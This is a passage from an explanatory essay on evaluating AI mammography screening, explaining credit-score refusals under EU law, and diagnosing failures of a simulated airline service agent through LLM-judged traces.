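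The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed.

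ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. But a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, and the expert panel behind *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls it nonsignificant. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do about half as much reading without many more cancers slipping through. It is weak evidence that fewer slip through.

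Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but by the end of the two years doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI procedure found 76 more cancers at screening, but doctors found only 11 fewer in the AI group afterwards. The remaining difference of 65 must come from cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, cancers that would never have caused harm, or chance.

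Sensitivity in the trial was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355). Most of this improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI procedure had prevented no interval cancers, and the AI group had had 93 like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Finding those cancers may still have helped the women. The additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the 23 additional *in situ* cancers, which had not spread from where they began, 12 were high-grade and none were low-grade, the grade most likely to be harmless. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team will study the next round of screening. If the AI procedure caught dangerous cancers early, the women screened with it should have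 fewer advanced cancers later.

The trial used one brand of scanner and one program, and all the radiologists worked at one center. Most of them had long experience, so hospitals with less experienced staff might get different results.

### Which part of the procedure helped

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), describes the two groups as two complete ways of reading mammograms. They differ in the number of readers, the scores and marks on the screen, and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were found because of the model, the routing rule or the marks.

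The saving in work is easier to explain, because nearly all of it comes from the routing rule. In the early safety analysis, which covered about 80,000 women, 92% of the AI group scored 1 to 9. If one radiologist reads each of their mammograms and two read each of the rest, the average is about 1.08 readings per woman instead of 2, not counting meetings about difficult cases. Randomly assigning 92% of women to a single reader would have saved as much work, though it would probably have missed more cancers.

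The model sorted the women well. In the safety analysis, 208 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were among the 2,875 women who scored 10. But two radiologists working without the software might have found most of the same cancers. Lång's team is now running the software on the other group's mammograms, which will show whether radiologists with the software do better than those without it on examinations with similar scores. That comparison won't separate the effect of the marks from the effects of the displayed score and the flag.

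A trial with four groups could separate the effect of the routing from that of the display. In the table, 5.0 and 6.4 are MASAI's detection rates per 1,000 women, and the other two figures are invented.

| | Scores and marks hidden | Scores and marks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Software chooses one or two readers | 4.9 | 6.4 |

With these figures, showing the scores and marks adds 1.0 detected cancer per 1,000 when everyone has two readers, but 1.5 when the software chooses the number of readers. The difference of 0.5 is an *interaction effect*, the part of the result that comes from combining the two changes. Radiologists in the bottom-left group would need a single mixed worklist, because separate lists for single and double reading would reveal which women were at high risk. Researchers could not remove the model, because the routing and the marks both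 depend on it, but they could add a group that uses a different model under the same rules.

Such a trial would have to be very large. MASAI needed about 106,000 women to measure a difference of 1.4 cancers per 1,000. Measuring an effect half that size with the same certainty would require about four times as many women, or more than 400,000, and interaction effects usually require even more. Studies of this size are possible. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of AI in everyday screening that included 463,094 women. But nobody is likely to repeat such a large trial for every new version of the software.

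Researchers could get part of the answer with much less effort. MASAI's radiologists already read the high-scoring examinations first without the marks and then with them. If the software stored their decisions before and after they saw the marks, researchers could count the cancers that radiologists recalled only after seeing them. The count might overstate how much the marks help, because radiologists may look less carefully the first time if they know they will see the marks later.

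Comparing existing trials is no substitute. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the software acted as an independent reader whose results the radiologists could not see. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, radiologists working alone found 13.8% more cancers with the software, which suggests that the display can help without any routing. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two studies and MASAI into one average but advises readers not to use it, because the three studies had different research questions.

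### Three levels of test

The eye and breast studies tested their products at three levels, and a product can pass at one level and disappoint at the next.

1. *Accuracy on stored cases.* Researchers run the model on old images for which they know the right answer.
2. *Performance of people using the product.* Nurses or radiologists work with it under realistic conditions, and researchers measure their decisions, their speed and how often the product gives no answer.
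3. *Outcomes of the complete workflow.* Researchers compare what happens to patients under the new procedure and the old one.

Google's eye model passed at the first level but had problems at the second, because it couldn't help patients whose photographs the product rejected as ungradable. The later Thai study showed good accuracy in working clinics. It had no comparison group without the model and did not measure whether patients got treatment or kept their sight, so the third level is still unresolved.

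In tests on stored mammograms, 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the screening before the diagnosis, but in the trial the software reduced interval cancers by only 12%, and possibly not at all. A high score can't help a woman if the radiologist looks at the image and sees nothing wrong, and studies suggest that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram, even in hindsight.

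Older marking software did worse. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which clinics that adopted it found 34% more in situ cancers (a rise that could be due to chance) but no increase in invasive ones. The software also produced more false alarms, and its benefits did not justify its use in screening.

The first level, testing on stored images, is still useful because it is fast and exposes no patient to a bad model. It also helps explain later failures. If a model does well on stored images but patients still don't benefit, as can happen when nobody answers a sepsis alert, investigators know to look first at the product and the people around it.

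### When a changed product needs a new trial

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It was efficient for a medical trial because it used ordinary screening appointments, assigned women automatically and found most of the cancers through an existing registry. But it still required two years of follow-up, and the result applies to version 1.7.0 with MASAI's settings.

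Those settings vary. In an earlier version, users chose the cutoff above which the software marked a suspicious area. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* gives the default cutoff as 60, while MASAI used 42. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a setup in which the software scores each examination from 1 to 98 and sorts it into three categories. A hospital with that setup can't copy MASAI's rule directly, because a score of 10 would mean a very low risk.

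A sensible test is whether the change removes a safeguard or alters what people see and do. Three possible changes to the MASAI procedure, with counts from the safety analysis, show the difference.

Using two readers for scores of 8 and 9 as well would have added 6,351 readings to the 46,345 in the AI group, or 14%. A hospital could make this change and watch the recall rate, since no patient would have fewer readers and the hospital can work out the extra workload in advance.

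If no radiologist had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, there would have been 30,464 fewer readings, about two thirds of the total, but six of the 244 cancers found at screening would have been missed. This change needs a new trial. Radiologists recalled 114 women with scores of 1 to 9 because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, and someone else would have to act on those reports. Radiologists might also read images differently if they saw only the riskier ones.

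A new version of the model under the old rules falls between these two. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This would show whether women with known cancers still score 10 and how many other women do. In the trial only 7% of women scored 10, although the software's makers had aimed for 10%. A version that hit the target would send about 1,100 more women per 40,000 to a second reader.

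Stored images can't show how radiologists would react to different marks. If a new version changes the marks a great deal, a group of radiologists should first read old cases with it, which is a test at the second level. A screening program could also keep randomly assigning some women to the old version for a while. The image archive can make these assignments automatically, and the first results come quickly. MASAI's team had preliminary figures on cancer detection a week after extracting the data.

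Monitoring works best for things that are frequent and show up quickly, such as rejected images, slow uploads, recalls and the share of women at each score. It is less good at proving a benefit. In November 2021, the capital region of Denmark began using software to decide whether one or two readers should check each mammogram, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists’ Mammography Workload*. Detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These results are encouraging, but other changes between the two periods could also explain them.

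Rare and slow outcomes are even harder to monitor. At MASAI's rate, a program that screens 50,000 women a year would have about 78 interval cancers. A faulty update that raised the number by 20% would add about 16, but chance alone often moves such a count by 9 in either direction, and the full count takes two years to come in. In the Thai clinics, by contrast, a daily tally of rejected photographs could have exposed the problem within the first week.

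## Credit refusals that pass through several models and firms

A bank that refuses a loan over a low credit score often can't tell why the score was low, because another company calculated it.

Suppose Omar applies for a loan. His request goes through a longer chain than Dana's did.

1. Lenders and phone companies report how Omar pays his bills to a *credit bureau*, a company that collects such records.
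2. The bureau's model turns the records into a score, which the bureau sells to the bank.
3. The bank's own model combines the score with Omar's income into an index.
4. The bank's software compares the index with a cutoff.
5. The software applies policy rules, which can refuse Omar whatever his index is.

The bank writes to Omar that it refused him because of his credit score. That may be true, but he can't change a score directly. His score could be low because of late payments, which he can dispute if the record is wrong, a heavily used credit card, which he could pay down, or a short credit history, which will lengthen only with time. The bank doesn't know which of these lowered his score. The bureau does, but it doesn't have the bank's cutoff.

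### One refusal in numbers

Suppose the bank's index is half the bureau score plus income in thousands of euros, and the cutoff is 360. The bank compares Omar with a reference borrower with a score of 700 and an income of €40,000, which gives an index of 390. Omar has a score of 600 and an income of €35,000, so his index is 335.

The credit score accounts for 50 of the 55 points between them and income for 5, so "credit score" is an accurate main reason. The bureau can be more specific, because it knows that Omar lost 80 of his 100 score points to late payments and 20 to heavy card use. Each lost score point lowers his index at the bank by half a point. The 55 points can therefore be traced to 40 for late payments, 10 for card use and 5 for income.

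The next table shows what happens if Omar matches the reference borrower on some of these and not on others.

| What Omar changes | Bureau score | Bank's index | Clears the cutoff of 360? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 600 | 335 | no |
| income | 600 | 340 | no |
| card use | 620 | 345 | no |
| card use and income | 620 | 350 | no |
| late payments | 680 | 375 | yes |

If the bank tells Omar only to improve his score, he may well pay off the card, since that is quickest, and get refused again. Knowing that he needs a score of 650 would help a little, but he still wouldn't know how to reach it.

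Suppose the late payments were a phone company's mistake and the bureau deletes them. Omar's index rises to 375, but the bank still refuses him. It has a rule against lending to anyone who has lived at their current address for less than a year, and Omar moved four months ago. The shares of 40, 10 and 5 didn't reflect this rule because it doesn't affect the index.

Applying the averaging rule behind SHAP to the decision instead of the index assigns half the blame to the late payments, half to the residence rule, and none to card use or income. As with the two braking faults in Tempe, an equal split doesn't show that neither repair works alone. It would help Omar more to be told that he has to get the record corrected and then wait eight months.

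### Passing shares back through a series of models

Real scoring models are rarely as simple as "half the score plus income". Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proposed a method for more complicated chains. (Shapley values are the shares that SHAP's averaging rule produces.) The method starts at the last model and works backwards:

share passed back = bureau's share × (bank's share for the score ÷ difference in score)

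For Omar's late payments that is 80 × (50 ÷ 100) = 40. In a longer chain, each company repeats this step. Chen and colleagues prove that the shares at every stage add up to the full difference between the applicant's final result and the reference borrower's.

The answer is exact in a linear chain like Omar's. Suppose instead that the bank takes 50 points off the index of anyone who scores below 650 and nothing off anyone else's. Omar still loses 50 points because of his score, and the method still attributes 40 to late payments and 10 to card use. But late payments alone would have put him at 620 and lost him all 50 points, while card use alone would have left him at 680 and taken none, so the exact shares are 50 for late payments and 0 for card use.

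The choice of reference borrower also matters more in this chain. Suppose the bank chooses one with a score of 660, and Omar scores 60 points lower, with 40 of those points due to late payments and 20 to his other problem. Either problem alone would now put him below 650.

| Reference borrower's score | Exact shares (late payments, card use) | Shares passed back |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50 and 0 | 40 and 10 |
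| 660 | 25 and 25 | 33.3 and 16.7 |
| average of the two | 37.5 and 12.5 | 36.7 and 13.3 |

Card use's share of the blame goes from zero to half, although neither Omar nor the bank's model has changed. A different reference borrower would also change the shares in a linear model, but each lost point of score would always have the same effect. Here the effect of a point depends on whether the comparison starts above or below 650.

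Chen and colleagues recommend calculating the shares against many reference borrowers, one at a time, and averaging the results. Averaging cancels most of the error in the table, but this isn't guaranteed. The method also doesn't specify which borrowers to include. More generally, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that although the Shapley value is provably the only fair division under certain conditions, it can be applied to a model in many ways that give different answers.

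Chen and colleagues suggest choosing reference cases that resemble the applicant in traits nobody can change, such as age and sex. They illustrate this with a model that predicts death within fifteen years. Age and sex dominate the explanation of a 74-year-old man's result when he is compared with the general population, but when he is compared with other older men, sex drops out and physical activity matters much more. That suits a patient who wants to know what he can do. In lending, it has a serious drawback. If a bank compares women only with women, the explanation will show no effect of sex even if the model penalizes women. An applicant who wants advice and a regulator looking for discrimination therefore need different reference groups.

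### How well the method did in a simulation

To test the method on lending, the researchers took a data set on home-equity credit and divided its 22 inputs into three groups, as if they belonged to a fraud-scoring company, a credit bureau and a bank. They trained a model on each of the first two groups, then fed the two scores and the remaining inputs to a third model. The whole chain predicted repayment with a modest AUC of 0.68. They explained its predictions for 1,000 applicants, comparing each applicant with 100 reference borrowers.

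Explaining the bank's model alone showed only that the fraud and credit scores mattered a great deal. The passed-back shares showed which inputs affected those scores, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last missed payment. To check the shares, the researchers hid the five inputs with the largest shares and measured how far the prediction moved. The method did about as well as the best alternatives, which need all three models in one place, and was several orders of magnitude faster.

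This is good evidence that the shares at least roughly track what the chain does, but not that a borrower could use them. According to the paper, the credit score favored applicants with a *low* number of months since their last missed payment, the opposite of what you would expect. This is probably because the data set marks people who have never missed a payment with a negative code, which a model treats as a very small number. A bureau that passed this back unedited would tell people that a recent missed payment had helped them.

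The original data also included an outside company's risk estimate, but the researchers removed it for clarity. The test therefore left out the one real example of a score whose calculation nobody in the chain could inspect.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up some of the guarantees of exact Shapley values. They think exact calculation or a simpler model may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, but say neither is feasible when each company keeps its model private.

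### What the companies have to reveal

To explain Omar's refusal, the bank would tell the bureau that his score had lost him 50 index points, and the bureau would reply with a split of those points into 40 and 10. Neither would hand over its model. But every company in the chain has to take part and use the same reference borrowers. Unless the companies invent these borrowers, they might have to share real customers' records with each other.

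The shares also let each firm infer part of the other's formula. The bureau knows that Omar's score was 100 points below the reference, so from a share of 50 it can work out that the bank counts each point as half. The bank can work out that late payments lowered Omar's score by 80 points. If it knows that he had four and the reference borrower had none, it can guess that each one took off 20 points. A few exchanges like this would be enough to reconstruct a short linear formula, but a complicated model would take more.

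No firm in the chain can easily check another's part of the explanation. If the bureau wrongly attributed 60 of the 100 points to card use, the total would still be correct. Someone with access to both models would have to rerun the chain to find the error, and companies are unlikely to grant that access unless the law requires it.

### When a score is itself a decision

European courts have approached this problem through the borrower's rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person consents. Someone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

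The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her its data on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

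If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not get an explanation from anyone. The bureau would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because, as the CJEU noted, lenders generally don't have the information. The court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

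The court relied on a finding by the German judges who had referred the case that a bank almost always refuses the loan if the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding. Two banks can therefore receive the same score from the same model, but the score can legally count as a decision about only one bank's customers.

"Draws strongly" is hard to measure. Suppose 200 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 190 of them, which looks like "almost all cases". If 100 of those 190 also broke a residence or income rule, and the bank would have refused them even with a perfect score, then the low score changed the outcome for 90 of the 200. The court's wording fits the first count better, since it describes what usually follows a low score. Omar needs the second count because the bank would have refused him anyway.

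### The procedure actually applied

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information that showed very good creditworthiness and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

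An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

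The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency could not use the complexity of its method as an excuse for not explaining it. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Fernández-Loría and colleagues proposed.

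The words "actually applied" rule out a general leaflet about credit scoring, and also an explanation of some other score, even an accurate one. If the agency had rated CK one way for the phone company and another way for her own information, it would have to explain the difference.

The judgment is less clear about where the agency's duty ends. The court's example of a result is a credit profile, not a phone contract. The agency could arguably meet its duty by telling Omar that his score would have been 680 without the late payments. He still wouldn't know whether 680 was enough, because only the bank knows its cutoff and its residence rule. The bank owes him a similar explanation if its refusal was fully automated. If a loan officer really reviews each case, Omar's claim against the bank under these GDPR articles is much weaker.

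The court ruled that a company that wants to keep a trade secret from a customer must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. It also found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would endanger a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. CK may therefore never see the formula, but the agency no longer makes the final decision about what it can withhold. She also has to rely on officials to check the explanation, and this judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favor.

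### German rulings and a new scoring law

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the claimants considered the scoring opaque and SCHUFA's answers inadequate. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026) reports that the judges' reasoning was less favorable to the company than the result.

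According to Rijo's summary of the judges' reasons, SCHUFA owes people an explanation if their score was decisive in a company's choice to accept or reject them. It must give its rating for each category of data and the relative weight of those ratings, and it cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The judges also criticized six regional appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. But the Dresden court must now examine the scores one by one, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

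Each claimant had already received a letter with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year, including a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. This was more than OQ got, but it didn't include how much each rating counted, so someone with poor ratings for both credit use and past defaults couldn't tell which mattered more.

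The letters also gave a *base score*, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The judges doubted that the right to an explanation covers it. This makes legal sense because no lender relies on the base score, but it is awkward for consumers because that is the score they are most likely to know. Slides by Blasek (2025) describe SCHUFA's method as using more than 250 criteria for six industry-specific scores, with over 100 of the criteria partly hard to explain. A correct explanation of the base score could therefore still fail to explain the score a phone company saw.

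SCHUFA is already replacing the old model, but Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts") against dismissing the rulings as outdated for that reason. She is right that the legal question will remain, because any later score can be just as decisive for a borrower, however many criteria it uses.

Section 37a of Germany's data protection law took effect on November 20, 2026, and sets conditions under which companies may use scores in automated decisions. Six days later, the country's data protection authorities explained its reach in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They treat the section only as an exception to the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR, so companies still need a separate legal basis under the GDPR to process data. They also expect companies that use legitimate interests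 as that basis to take the section's lists of criteria into account even when a score doesn't feed an automated decision. The protection therefore depends a little less on how strongly a particular lender relies on the score.

### The AI system's role under Article 86

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*) adds a right to explanation. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include judging people's creditworthiness. Its wording differs from the GDPR's in ways that matter to Omar.

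The decision must come from the *deployer*, the organization using the AI system, and be made "on the basis of the output". It need not be fully automated, so a loan officer's refusal can count. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer then has to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". This question is about the system as a whole, so the bank has to say whether the score decided the application, fed into an index, or only prompted an officer to look more closely. The article also requires an explanation of the decision's "main elements". For Omar, these would surely include the cutoff and the residence rule, even though ordinary software applies both.

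The article doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain how the AI system arrived at its output. A bank could tell Omar that each point of his score counted for half a point, that he fell 25 points short of the cutoff and that he had moved too recently, without mentioning the late payments. The reasons for a decisive score are arguably a main element too, but the text doesn't settle this.

When the bank buys the score, it is also unclear who the deployer is. The bureau may be the deployer because it runs the model, while the bank only receives a number. The bank's own index, a formula written by hand, may not count as an AI system. On a strict reading, the bank then makes the decision, but only the bureau is a deployer. The CJEU closed much the same gap in the SCHUFA case. A court could close this one in the same spirit, or treat the bank as using the bureau's AI system.

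Article 86 also applies only "to the extent that" EU law doesn't already provide the right elsewhere. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organizations' umbrella group, reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. AlgoSoc therefore asks what the article adds, and concludes that it can still be useful. It is most clearly useful for decisions with real human involvement. The words "to the extent" may also let Omar use both laws for different parts of one refusal.

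| What Omar needs to know | Who knows it | Likely legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments cost him 80 score points | bureau | GDPR, if the bank draws strongly on the score |
| How the score affected the bank's decision | bank | GDPR if the refusal was fully automated, otherwise Article 86 |
| The cutoff and the residence rule | bank | the same |

BEUC argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide how courts interpret Article 86 too, because both concern a right to explanation and both use the word "meaningful". It wants companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. The analogy is sensible, but BEUC advocates for consumers, and the two provisions require different things. Courts could accept its view of what makes an explanation clear and still require less information about the model under Article 86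 than under the GDPR.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Lenders have a serious argument against full explanations, which could give competitors the scoring formula and show borrowers how to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay.

The risk of revealing secrets depends on how exact the explanation is. A competitor that collected letters from a few dozen customers, each listing shares like 40, 10 and 5, could work out the weights of a simple model. Omar only needs to know that correcting the late payments would bring him above the cutoff, that paying off the card would not, and that the residence rule blocks him for another eight months. A company can explain that in words and keep the exact calculation for the authority or the court.

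However, vague explanations are harder to disprove, and CK's case shows that a company can send an explanation that doesn't match what happened. So somebody with access to both models should regularly sample refusals, make the change each letter recommends, and rerun the whole chain, including the cutoff and policy rules. In Omar's case, a letter that mentioned only late payments would fail this check at the last step.

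Gaming is a different problem, and neither CJEU judgment discusses it. A borrower with an index of 355 might learn that card use has lowered it by 10 points. She could borrow from her brother, clear the card just before the card company reports her balance, get the loan at 365, and then run the card up again to repay him. Her index would rise without any improvement in her finances. At the prices in Dana's example, the bank breaks even at a default rate of 20%, so it would lose money on borrowers like her if a quarter of them defaulted. The bank would probably respond by raising the cutoff or giving card use less weight, which would make it harder for careful customers to get loans.

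Other parts of the explanation carry much less risk. If Omar disputes a false entry, the score becomes more accurate, which helps the bank. A borrower who tried to game the score by paying every bill on time for a year would need a lot of time and money. A borrower could evade the residence rule by registering at a relative's address, but a bank that depends on the rule should check addresses anyway.

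Secrecy is easiest to defend for fraud checks. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and explaining this to a fraudster would help them choose which identity to steal. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for AI systems that detect financial fraud. Because the method produces shares at every stage, a bank could break down the credit score for the applicant but report the fraud score as a single item.

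A lender worried that applicants will use explanations to game their scores could test for this. It could give detailed explanations to a random half of the applicants it refuses and short ones to the rest, then track those who reapply and get a loan. If borrowers who got detailed explanations default more often than borrowers with the same score who got short ones, they have improved their scores more than their finances, and the lender has evidence for withholding particular details. If they default no more often, telling applicants what to fix has not hurt the lender.

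## Explaining the failures of a simulated airline service agent

Omar's application goes through the same steps as everyone else's. But in a customer-service agent, the model chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one, and the same request can lead to different steps each time. The model only writes text, and the harness runs a loop that carries out each step and returns the result to the model.

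1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model writes either a message to the customer or a *tool call*, such as an instruction to cancel a booking.
3. The harness runs the tool, which may look something up or change the airline's records.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation, and the loop starts again.

As the loop runs, both the airline's records and the agent's current understanding of the customer's situation change. That understanding exists only in the conversation. Researchers call both "state", and problems arise when the two don't match. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls, tool results and changes of state.

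### A trace with one early mistake

Suppose Leila has two bookings and asks an airline's agent to cancel her trip to Denver.

| Step | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up Leila's bookings | K41 and M88 |
| 2 | look up K41 | Chicago, May 20 |
| 3 | look up M88 | Denver, May 12 |
| 4 | "The Denver trip is K41"; look up the refund rules for K41 | full refund |
| 5 | ask Leila to confirm that she wants to cancel the Denver trip | "Yes, please" |
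| 6 | cancel K41 | canceled, $310 refunded |
| 7 | tell Leila that her Denver trip is canceled | |

The mistake is in step 4, but it does no harm until step 6. By then the cancellation passes every check the airline's software is likely to make, because K41 exists, belongs to Leila and is refundable, and she has said yes. She loses her Chicago trip and still has a ticket to Denver that she thinks was cancelled.

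A feature attribution for the tool call in step 6 would probably give the largest share to the sentence in step 4, because that is where the wrong number came from. This would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the sentence contradicts steps 2 and 3. Somebody has to compare the steps to find that out. (A small change to the wrapper would also have saved the Chicago trip. If ordinary software had written the question in step 5 from the airline's records, Leila would have read "Chicago, May 20" and said no.)

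### Job postings, airline tasks and web tasks

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested whether methods for explaining single predictions can also diagnose failures that develop over many steps. They first applied feature attribution to an ordinary prediction task, training a logistic regression on weighted word counts and a small neural network to sort job postings into IT and non-IT. SHAP and LIME gave sensible results, with "software" pushing a posting toward IT and "accounting" pushing it away.

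The researchers then varied the inputs slightly and measured how stable the ranking of influential words was, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61. A high score doesn't show that the ranking is correct, since a method that always gave the same wrong ranking would score 1.

The analysis of the agents used traces. The model o4-mini worked through 50 tasks from TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent searches, rebooks and cancels flights in a simulated airline's software. GPT-4.1 worked through 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which involve finding information on the web. Both models date from spring 2025, and agents have since improved so much that the mix of mistakes may be different now.

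Another language model, GPT-5, judged each trace once, marking whether the agent had violated any of six requirements. It received the actions, tool calls and results, but not the right answer or the outcome, so it could not mark a violation simply because a run had failed. The counts below come from the paper's percentages for the airline tasks.

| Category | A flag means that the agent | Flags in 19 failed runs | Flags in 31 successful runs |
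|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | acted against the customer's goal | 12 | 13 |
| Plan adherence | did not keep to a coherent plan | 4 | 4 |
| Tool correctness | called a tool with invalid details | 6 | 14 |
| Tool choice | used the wrong tool for the job | 5 | 9 |
| State consistency | lost track of the situation | 10 | 6 |
| Error recovery | did not notice or fix an error | 13 | 21 |

A good judge would flag Leila's trace for state consistency, because step 4 contradicts what the agent had just looked up. It would also flag error recovery, because the agent never caught the mistake. It would pass tool choice and tool correctness, since canceling was the right operation and K41 is a valid number. It could either flag or pass intent alignment, because the agent was trying to do what Leila asked but did something else.

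The main result is that the judge flagged problems with state consistency in 53% of failed airline runs and 19% of successful ones, making them 2.7 times as common in failures. Runs with this flag succeeded 38% of the time, and runs without it 74% of the time. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, but the figure compares different runs and doesn't measure a causal effect. A hard task takes more steps, which gives an agent more chances both to lose track and to fail for an unrelated reason. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

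### Do the numbers hold up?

The paper's results table lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but all twelve of its airline percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures. For example, the published figure of 52.6% matches 10 of 19 failures, and no whole number out of 22 gives that percentage (11 would be 50% and 12 would be 54.5%).

The simplest explanation is that the analysis counted three failed runs as successes. The corrected ratio would be 2.1 if none of those three runs had a state flag and 5.5 if all of them did. The direction of the result is the same in both cases, but its size is uncertain.

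A bigger worry is that the gap arose by chance. If state flags had nothing to do with success, a gap as large as 10 out of 19 against 6 out of 31 would appear about 3% of the time. That would be reasonably good evidence if the researchers had chosen this one category in advance, but they looked at six, and the chance that at least one of six unrelated categories shows a gap this unlikely is about 15%. With the less favorable correction, 10 out of 22 against 6 out of 28, the 3% figure rises to about 13%. Losing track of state is a plausible way for an agent to fail, as Leila's case shows, so the finding may well be right. Repeating the test with a few hundred runs would settle the question.

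The web results support few conclusions because only two runs succeeded. The paper reports 17.39% accuracy, though two out of 33 is 6%; the higher figure may include partial credit. It calls choosing the wrong tool a decisive failure on these tasks because the judge flagged it in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. If those 15 flags had been assigned to the 33 runs at random, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged. Plan adherence also gets an infinite ratio, based on a single flagged run.

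Even if the state result is real, it doesn't establish Chaduvula and colleagues' conclusion that reviewing traces "consistently pinpoints" failures within individual runs. On average, the judge flagged 2.6 categories in a failed airline run and 2.2 in a successful one, so a developer who looked only at the flags could hardly tell the two apart. Nine of the 19 failures had no state flag.

To show that the judge finds the step that went wrong, researchers would need to test it on traces where they already knew the faulty step, either because they had planted the fault or because people had found it. There is reason to doubt that the judge would do well. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leading models were unreliable at identifying and diagnosing failures in human-annotated traces.

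### Trying both methods on the same runs

The experiment had so far used attribution on job postings and trace review on agents, so the contrast between the two could come from the tasks as much as from the methods. To apply attribution to agents too, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each agent run to its six flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and explained that regression with SHAP.

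Intent alignment got the largest average share, with state consistency and tool correctness close behind. Tool correctness ranks high because its flags were, oddly, more common in successful airline runs. The researchers suggest that these flags mark small errors an agent can recover from. They conclude that attribution can summarize which kinds of behavior go with success overall, but cannot locate what went wrong in a particular run.

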